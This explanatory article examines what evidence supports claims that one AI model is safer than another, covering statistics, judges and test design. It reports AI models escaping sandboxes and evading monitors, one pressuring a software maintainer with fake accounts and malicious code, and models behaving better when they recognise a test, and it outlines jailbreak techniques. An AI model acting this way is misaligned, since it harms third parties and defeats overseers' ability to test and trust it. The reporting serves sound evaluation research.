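# What evidence should be required before claiming that one AI model is safer than another

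## What does the claim that one AI model is safer than another assert?

A comparative safety claim is a public statement that one artificial intelligence (AI) model is safer than, or as safe as, another model or group of models. Developers mostly make these claims on the day they release a model. Any evidence is usually in the system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Nearly all these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They now write software and operate computers as well as hold conversations, so a safety failure can be a deleted database or an offensive reply.

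In 2026 these two companies made claims of very different strength. OpenAI announced a new model on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra*, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In this field, "aligned" means that a model does what its developer and users intend, which is only part of what most people mean by safe. A week later OpenAI made a more exact claim in a second *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for business customers. It reported that on an internal test Astra had produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

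In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as the most aligned model in its Opus line and the "least susceptible to being tricked into misuse", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic made a more modest claim about Claude Mythos 5, released in June, saying that its level of misaligned behaviour was low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". When it launched Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had called that model's safety profile "as good as, or better than, any other frontier model" (frontier models are the most capable models of their time).

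OpenAI made another claim after the attorneys general of eight US states sued it on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT's users, including teenagers. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product "that many other AI products lack". Platformer, a newsletter, reported the statement in an article that newsroomamerica.com republished as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

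Few of the people who act on such claims can rerun the tests. Companies rely on the claims when they give a model access to customer records, and OpenAI aimed the 89% figure at those companies. Parents rely on them when they let a teenager use a chatbot. Regulators are also an audience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to a compliance framework that the company keeps for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Investors have money at stake, since a false safety claim can be expensive. Platformer's article reports that a New Mexico jury and judge ordered a total of $942 million in penalties and relief against Meta in a case about its public claims that its platforms were safe for children.

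### Four types of claim

Writing these statements as inequalities shows that they assert quite different things. For one harm, such as deleting a user's files without permission, in one setting, let *p*(new) be the share of cases in which the new model does the harm, and *p*(ref) the share for the reference model, which the developer compares the new one with.

A **superiority claim** is a claim that *p*(new) is smaller than *p*(ref). OpenAI's statement about Astra and Sol is a superiority claim that also gives the size of the difference. The underlying rates were 2.4% and 22.0%, a relative reduction of 89%. This comparison doesn't imply anything about a third model.

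A **non-inferiority claim** is weaker. It asserts that the new model is not worse by more than a stated margin *M*, so that *p*(new) < *p*(ref) + *M*. Anthropic's "similar to that of Opus 4.8" is a claim of this kind, as is its statement in the Mythos 5 system card that the model performs "broadly comparably" to two earlier ones when attackers try to misdirect it. Neither specifies *M*. If Opus 4.8 misbehaved in 2% of cases, a reader could not tell whether 2.5% or 4% would still count as similar. Without a stated margin, it is hard to think of a result that would clearly prove either claim false.

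A **superlative** claims that a model is safer than every other model, so one safer rival is enough to make it false. OpenAI's table of alignment results has an empty column for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the table cannot support a claim about every model. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model *tested*. That claim matches the scope of the data, which cover five models from two companies. Anthropic's superlative about Opus 5 is even easier to check, because Anthropic owns every model in the Opus line and can test them all. Its claim about Opus 4.6 covers the whole industry, as a superlative does, but allows for ties.

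**Vague praise** asserts no inequality. "Industry-leading" names no harm and no rival, and courts often treat such language as opinion. The other half of OpenAI's October sentence is a factual claim that other products lack a feature. OpenAI had described its own features two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company moves anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, into a version with stronger protections and more parental controls.

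Some rivals do lack this. Semafor reported that Anthropic requires users to enter a birthday that makes them over 18, so Claude didn't need a version for teenagers. OpenAI's statement may therefore be true of Claude, but a parent would learn very little from it about which company does more to keep a 15-year-old from harm. Having a feature also doesn't show that it works. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) warned parents that age prediction and automated protections still have limits.

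### What a complete claim has to state

To interpret even a plain claim that one model is safer, a reader needs to know which model it is being compared with, the kind of harm, the users and tasks, the model version and its safeguards, and the date. OpenAI's 89% figure is a good example because the company supplied most of these details elsewhere, but not in the phrase that customers will remember.

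The comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI offers it to developers and in its work products; the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly, according to a footnote. The harms are mishaps during computer use, such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. OpenAI selected tasks adversarially to provoke misbehaviour, so the 2.4% figure does not estimate how often ordinary office jobs would go wrong. OpenAI told business customers that it ran the test "during training", so the tested model may not have been identical to the released one. Anthropic avoids this doubt in its own system card by stating that results come from the model's final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

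How much safer one model appears than another can depend heavily on which tasks and harms are compared. On the adversarial tasks, Sol went wrong about nine times as often as Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks drawn from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. On a test that gave each model a very difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. All three comparisons favour Astra, the newer model, which is evidence that it is safer, but they differ too much to give a single figure for how much safer.

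The date matters because the models available for comparison keep changing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's new frontier model. Anyone who repeats the 3 September claim about "the world's most aligned model" in December needs new tests. Products also change between releases. Anthropic dealt with some child-safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 largely by updating the instructions that its chat service, claude.ai, gives the model, and left the training fix for a later release.

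### The bare model and the product

Customers use a model together with everything the developer has put around it, such as standing instructions, filters, and a requirement for confirmation before risky steps. A safety claim may be true of the model alone but misleading about the product, or the reverse. OpenAI's results on its internal computer-use benchmark show the size of this problem. The table gives the rate of unintended outcomes for the models alone and with Auto-review, an automated check on what a model is about to do.

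| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – |

Astra's lead over Sol is 19.6 percentage points in the first column and 2.5 in the second. The smaller lead is relevant to a business that already runs Sol with Auto-review and is thinking of upgrading, and the larger one to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI has become better at training models.

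Comparing figures from different columns would be worse. Sol with Auto-review has a lower failure rate than Claude Fable 5.1 without it, although Sol alone fails more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.1 alone. OpenAI avoided this by running all the models through the same generic harness, the software that lets a model see a screen and act on it, and leaving its own extra protections off. It also disclosed that provider-side safeguards still differed and that Codex users never encounter the set-up without confirmations. The comparison is a fair attempt to rank the models themselves, but it is much less informative about which company's product will delete fewer files.

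*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would score similarly because the model was the same. That inference is reasonable for a habit that comes from training, such as deceiving the user. It would fail for help with a cyberattack, because the two products have different safeguards against it.

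Ordinary instructions can also change results. The 5.1 model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it handled these requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai.

### Able to do harm, or inclined to

Safety also has two components, dangerous capabilities and a tendency to misbehave, and one can improve while the other gets worse. A dangerous capability is something a model could do, or help a person do, if somebody got it to try. A tendency to misbehave is what the model does without anyone wanting it to. Anthropic relied on both when it assessed Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and, separately, that it showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

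Mythos 5.2 may be as safe as the older Claude Opus 5.5 in its tendencies but less safe in its capabilities. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He also quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that is more useful to experts is also more useful to experts with bad intentions, so the risk of misuse depends on how well the safeguards keep such people out.

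OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned" model, but Astra is also the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

Even when a comparison covers only tendencies, a model can improve on one harm and get worse on another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more easily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. But it also found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to report falsely that it has finished a task. A programmer working alone would probably prefer Mythos 5.1, while a firm that worries about what its own staff might ask for would prefer Opus 5. Anthropic called the findings a "slight regression"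 on overall misaligned behaviour, but any overall score is a weighted sum of separate harms, and different weights could turn the regression into an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much there is to weigh, with separate chapters on resistance to attack, health, hallucinations, alignment and the ease of monitoring the model.

A model can be safer than another without being safe. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's behavioural audit, but in the same document the company raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

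Comparisons of capability have the same logical parts. OpenAI also called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but that holds only on some tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6% against 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, OpenAI's own table has Astra at 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7.

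The comparison also depends on test conditions. On a test of recent flaws in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Sol's score was low because of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The higher score reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

### From test results to a claim

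Most of these percentages come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. When the tasks are attacks, meaning attempts to get a model to do something forbidden, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another AI model, and one that counts too few attacks as successful will make any model look safer than it is.

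The percentage in the table is an estimate. The developer wants to know the estimand, which is the true rate in some defined kind of use. For example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That is about 466 violations per million outputs. OpenAI based the figure on conversations people had been having with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the estimand is the rate in conversations like those. If users bring different requests to the new model, the true rate will change even if the model stays the same.

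The estimate can also differ from the truth by chance. For example, the two products with Auto-review had failure rates of 1.8% and 4.3%, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many tasks these figures were based on. If each model had attempted 279 tasks, with 5 failures for Astra and 12 for Sol, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.3 to 5.4 percentage points. The 95% means that if someone repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

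This interval includes zero, so the results are compatible with the two products being equally safe. The difference is not statistically significant, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 tasks for each model and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 1.0 to 4.0 points and the difference becomes significant. Anthropic reasons this way when it reports that Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions was slightly below Mythos 5's but "within error bars", the lines on a chart that mark such an interval.

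A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If two models' true failure rates were 1.8% and 4.3%, a test with 1,000 tasks per model would detect the difference about 90% of the time, but a test with 279 tasks per model would detect it only about 40% of the time. A developer who ran the smaller test would probably find no significant difference and might call the models "similar", even though one fails more than twice as often as the other.

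## When do two safety scores measure the same thing?

A larger test gives a more precise score, but two scores still aren't comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things, and that many conclusions about which AI system is safer don't follow from those rates.

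They compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. Inferring that the new treatment would also do better among patients in general requires enough patients to rule out luck. Calling the treatment superior also assumes that three-year survival is the right criterion, rather than side effects or cost.

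Now suppose that the researchers had measured survival after two years on the new treatment but after three years on the standard one. Some patients die in the third year whichever treatment they take, so the comparison would be biased toward the new treatment, and adding a million patients would not remove that bias. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that any reasonable medical study would do this, but they found equivalent comparisons in well-cited studies of AI.

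They set out two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison meaningful. **Conceptual coherence** means that the two estimands, the true quantities behind the scores, are worth comparing. **Measurement validity** means that each score measures its own estimand accurately. Comparing two-year with three-year survival lacks conceptual coherence. A trial that counted three-year survival in both groups but missed more deaths in one of them would lack measurement validity.

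To check whether two safety scores measure the same thing, a reader has to know the estimand of each, meaning the quantity it is meant to estimate. For attacks on a model, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with a threat model, which specifies what counts as a successful attack, what kinds of request the attackers make, and what resources, information and access they have. The tester must also choose how to combine several attempts at the same request into one result. Two scores that differ on any of these points may estimate different quantities.

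In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published a result that depends heavily on what is counted. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a program monitored their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier.

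The 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Mythos 5.2 therefore escaped unnoticed in at most 16% of all runs. The 45% is a better measure of how well the model can evade a monitor, and the 16% of how often it would do so in this test. To tell whether it escapes more often per run than older models, readers would also need the older models' refusal rates.

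### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The older method succeeded on 31% of harmful requests and the new one on 89%. But for each request, the researchers scored a single response from the older method, whereas they generated 392 responses with the new one and scored the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The new method may well be better, but comparing these two success rates doesn't establish that.

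Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models from Meta. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting for how varied the responses are, while the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the responses became more varied. In another test, they asked each question 50 times without a jailbreak and succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

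The failure rate on one try and the failure rate over many tries are both legitimate measures, but they can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a harmful request, while model B always gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and never to the rest. On one try, A fails on 1% of requests and B on 2%. After 100 tries at each request, A has failed at least once on about 63% of them, and B still on only 2%. A company should prefer A if it is worried about staff who ask once, and B if it is worried about an attacker who keeps trying. Anyone who claims that one of the models is safer needs to specify which situation they mean.

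In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much choices like these matter. They ran eight attack methods against three small models that anyone can download: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 50 harmful requests for every attack and scored the results with three procedures.

On Vicuna, an attack that places the request inside a fictional story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses per request. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack also ran one line of search instead of five.

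### What the judge counts as a failure

The largest discrepancy in the Oldenburg study came from the choice of judge. One family of attacks translates the request into languages with little training text, then translates the response back into English. Testing 50 requests on three models gave 150 cases. Keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, counted 144 successes (96.0%). A classifier trained on people's preferences between answers counted 94. Qwen3-30B, a larger language model following written scoring instructions, classified 4 as successes (2.7%). This family ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under Qwen3-30B.

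The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. In those cases, the model neither refused nor helped anyone do harm.

Nguyen and colleagues are careful to say that this reversed the ranking of attacks and not of models. Llama 2 gave in least often overall and Vicuna most often, whichever judge they used. How much safer Llama 2 looked is another matter. These are the study's success rates averaged over the eight attacks:

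| Scoring procedure | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Depending on the scoring method, a developer could use the same attacks to report that Llama 2 complies 48% or 79% less often than Vicuna. The comparison can change even more for a single attack. Keyword matching rates Qwen3 and Vicuna as almost equally vulnerable to the rewording attack, with attack success rates of 100% and 98%, while the Qwen3-30B judge gives rates of 4% and 64%.

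None of these columns is necessarily correct. The researchers did not check Qwen3-30B against independent human labels or repeat the whole experiment, and they do not claim that their results are statistically significant. Qwen3-30B was also judging a smaller model from its own family, and language models sometimes favour their own output.

Keyword matching is a crude version of a very common shortcut, treating refusal as safety. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 test prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies, and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. On a test like this, a model that answers the dating question scores as less safe than one that refuses, and a model that refuses everything gets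 a perfect score.

A model may also refuse a request once and comply when it receives the same request again. In the Oldenburg study, Llama 2 scored 0% under all three procedures when the researchers sent the 50 requests once, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request 100 times, keyword matching gave 100% and the Qwen3-30B judge gave 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

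For models that act on a computer, refusal is often irrelevant. A request to tidy a folder is harmless, but an agent can still fail by deleting the wrong files.

### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

Even a sensible judge makes mistakes, and a comparison can go wrong if it makes more of them on one model than on the other. Let *p* be a model's true rate of harmful answers, *d* the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The model's expected score is then

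*score* = *d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose two models each give 100 harmful answers in 1,000. One writes bluntly, and the judge catches 90 of its harmful answers. The other adds warnings and polite hedging to the same content, and the judge catches only 60. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of each model's 900 harmless answers, which adds 18 to each count. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 10.8% for the blunt model and 7.8% for the polite one. The polite model's developer could advertise 28% fewer harmful answers when the true difference is zero. Testing a million answers would not correct this error, and it would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

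A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still bias their scores differently, so a developer needs to report more than equal accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet their expected scores are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. As a result, the judge understates the first system's failure rate and overstates the second's.

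One team found that two of its judges often misread a safe habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did this with other models. Judges also vary greatly in quality. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of several sizes with GPT-5, a much stronger model. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges.

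If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the difference between their expected scores is (*d* − *f*) times the true difference, so any judge better than chance keeps the expected scores in the right order. This fits the Norwegian team's finding that judges often disagreed about a model's exact score but mostly agreed on which model was safer. But the judge's errors still shrink the gap, which makes it easier for a developer to claim that the two models are about equally safe. With the judge that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, true failure rates of 10% and 20% give expected scores only 5.8 points apart.

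Correcting the scores takes fairly little work. People can label a sample of answers from each model, estimate *d* and *f* for each model separately, and calculate the true rate as (*score* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). This gives 10% for both the blunt and the polite model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each model and found that studies rarely do. This correction matters most when rates are low. A judge that flags 2% of safe answers would give a score of 2% to a model that never failed, and OpenAI advertised a rate of 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

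### Other languages and other kinds of input

A comparison can be sound in one setting and wrong in another. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 with 363 attack scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish. Human translators prepared the Spanish versions, and nine native speakers in each language rated the responses without knowing which model had written them. An attack counted as successful if the rater gave the response anything above the lowest point on a five-point harm scale. These are the success rates for scenarios that used only text:

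| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |

Pixtral Large was by far the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. The top two models also changed places, though by a small margin. Different people rated the two languages, but more lenient Spanish raters alone would not explain the change, because leniency would lower every model's rate and Qwen Omni's rose. Ford and colleagues think that safety training teaches models to recognise manipulative phrasing mainly in English, so the same tricks work differently in another language.

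Adding images to attacks can also change the gap between two models' scores. When members of the same team tested the previous generation of models in English, text-only attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 14.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.5. With images, the rates were 8.4% and 7.0%, so the gap shrank from 15.8 percentage points to 1.4.

A buyer may need to know which model is safer in a very specific setting. Gautam and colleagues compared the Norwegian model Borealis with Google's Gemma 3 for public-sector work in Norway. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* reports that Borealis did better on health and public-service scenarios and had fewer critical failures overall, while Gemma 3 did better on several scenarios about the Norwegian language. The researchers recommend publishing the rate of critical failures next to the average score, since a good average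 can hide a few very bad answers. Their method supports comparative claims only for a fixed set of scenarios, scoring rules, judge and settings. If any of these changes, they treat the test as a new instrument, whose scores should not be compared directly with the old ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, adds a bias that is rare in medical trials. A safety test should predict how a model behaves in real use, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score too well. The error will be larger for models that recognise tests more often.

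Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure 凤凰网 also reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal states during its own behavioural audit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a model judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises the system card for giving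 little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

That missing estimate matters for any comparison between these models. Two equally safe models could each misbehave in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 2% of the tests they recognise. If one recognises 32% of tests, it will score 7.4%, and if the other recognises 43%, it will score 6.6%. A third, equally safe model that recognises 96% of tests would score 2.3% and appear more than three times as safe as the first. Real models may react less strongly to recognising a test, or not at all, but a developer who hasn't measured the reaction cannot rule out a distortion this large.

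One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot, and that the size of the change can differ sharply between neighbouring versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. With it, the rates were 53% and 7%. Fable 5.2 did better in both conditions, but its advantage was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task.

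Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though AISI (2026) reports that no real harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model appears to think everything is simulated.

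Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but they may not be safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether to credit better training or greater awareness of being tested. The attack rates alone can't settle this, because either would lower them. It would be more informative to use Peralice's approach of running every model with and without cues that it is in a test, and see whether the ranking holds.

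### Unequal effort

A developer that tests a rival's model against its own decides how hard to try to make each one fail. Suppose both models have a 1% chance of failing on each independent attempt. If the developer makes 10 attempts per request on one model and 90 on the other, the first will fail at least once on about 10% of requests and the second on about 60%, solely because of the difference in attempts.

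The bias can also favour the rival's model. The developer's staff may have spent months attacking their own model and only an afternoon attacking the rival's, which would make the rival look safer. They may also have full access to the inner workings of their own model but only paid API access to the other. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the tester constructs on the target itself, from transferred attacks, which the tester constructs on one model and then uses on another. If the developer builds its attacks on its own model and reuses them on the rival's, it is comparing direct attacks on its own model with transferred attacks on the rival's.

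In other ways, the comparison favors the developer's own model. The developer can keep training it until it passes an internal test, while the rival's model is run on that test for the first time. If the developer picks tasks because last year's model failed on them, the test is also biased against that model when it is compared with any newer one.

A safety score depends on the strength of the tester as well as the number of attempts. Gautam and colleagues used one model to probe another for bad behaviour and varied the size of both. The model under test had the largest influence on the score, with an effect size of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the probing model and 0.25 for the judge. When they added GPT-5 as a prober and judge, the prober's effect size rose to 0.39. A stronger prober lowered the scores of safe and unsafe models alike, and one that is too strong can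 push two models' scores so close to the bottom of the scale that the difference between them disappears. A developer could then describe two quite different models as equally unsafe, or could describe them as equally safe after using a prober too weak to find anything.

Outside testers sometimes get a version that customers can't buy. In the AISI test that led to the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Comparing that rate with one for a rival's public product, tested with all its filters running, would be unfair.

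Capability comparisons have the same problem in reverse, because there a low score makes the rival look bad. Careless instructions or too low a step limit can make a capable model look weak. The turn limit in OpenAI's browser test did this to OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that testers publish the number of responses they allowed, their rules for stopping, any other models they used and their access to the target. They also suggest showing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal effort, since one attack may use far more computing power to prepare each attempt. But with a curve for each model, a reader can compare the two at the same number of attempts and see whether attacks succeed less often against one of them throughout.

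## How much testing does it take to show a real difference?

Even when two scores measure the same thing, the difference between them may be due to chance. The amount of testing needed to rule that out depends mostly on the size of the difference. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test that counted how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. About 20 scenarios per model would be enough to show that Mythos 5.2 does better than Mythos 5, but showing that it does better than Opus 5.5 would take about 120,000 per model.

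### From a difference to a sample size

Both numbers come from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. If two models have failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and face *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

*SE* = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ].

The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a difference larger than that is statistically significant at the 5% level. A developer planning a test needs more room, because bad luck can make a real difference look smaller than it is. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. Solving for the number of scenarios per model gives

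*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.802. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

The formula gives about 122,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%, and 17 to distinguish 3.1% from 39%. A version that is more accurate for small samples gives about 20 for the second comparison.

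Anthropic's percentages also imply a minimum size for its test. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each ran once on the same number of scenarios, that number was at least 359, because no smaller number produces both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have failed 11 times, Opus 5.5 would have failed 12 times, and Mythos 5 would have failed about 140 times. The 95% interval for the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would run from about −2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so either of those two models could be the safer one.

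A test of that size therefore supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 breaks out less often than Mythos 5, but it cannot rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Even with 1,000 independent scenarios per model, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points is about 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. With 54,000 tasks per model, the size of OpenAI's simulation of Codex use, the test would still miss the difference more than half the time.

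A difference this small may not matter to a customer, but large relative improvements are also hard to detect when failures are rare. The following table applies the formula to a new model that fails exactly half as often as the old one:

| Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Scenarios per model | Expected failures of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 |
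| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 471,000 | 47 |

The last column hardly changes. To show that a new model has halved a failure rate, a developer needs to run enough scenarios for the old model to fail about 45 times.

Public benchmarks are usually much too small to detect a halving of a low failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 if the test looks only for improvement. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited collections of harmful requests, have 520 and 400 prompts. In Kaur's simulations, they detected the drop 22.6% and 18.7% of the time, respectively.

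Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 520 prompts per model and true rates of 1% and 0.5%, an observed difference usually has to be about one percentage point, twice the true difference, to reach significance. A developer that runs several small tests and advertises only the significant result will probably overstate the improvement.

### Overlapping error bars

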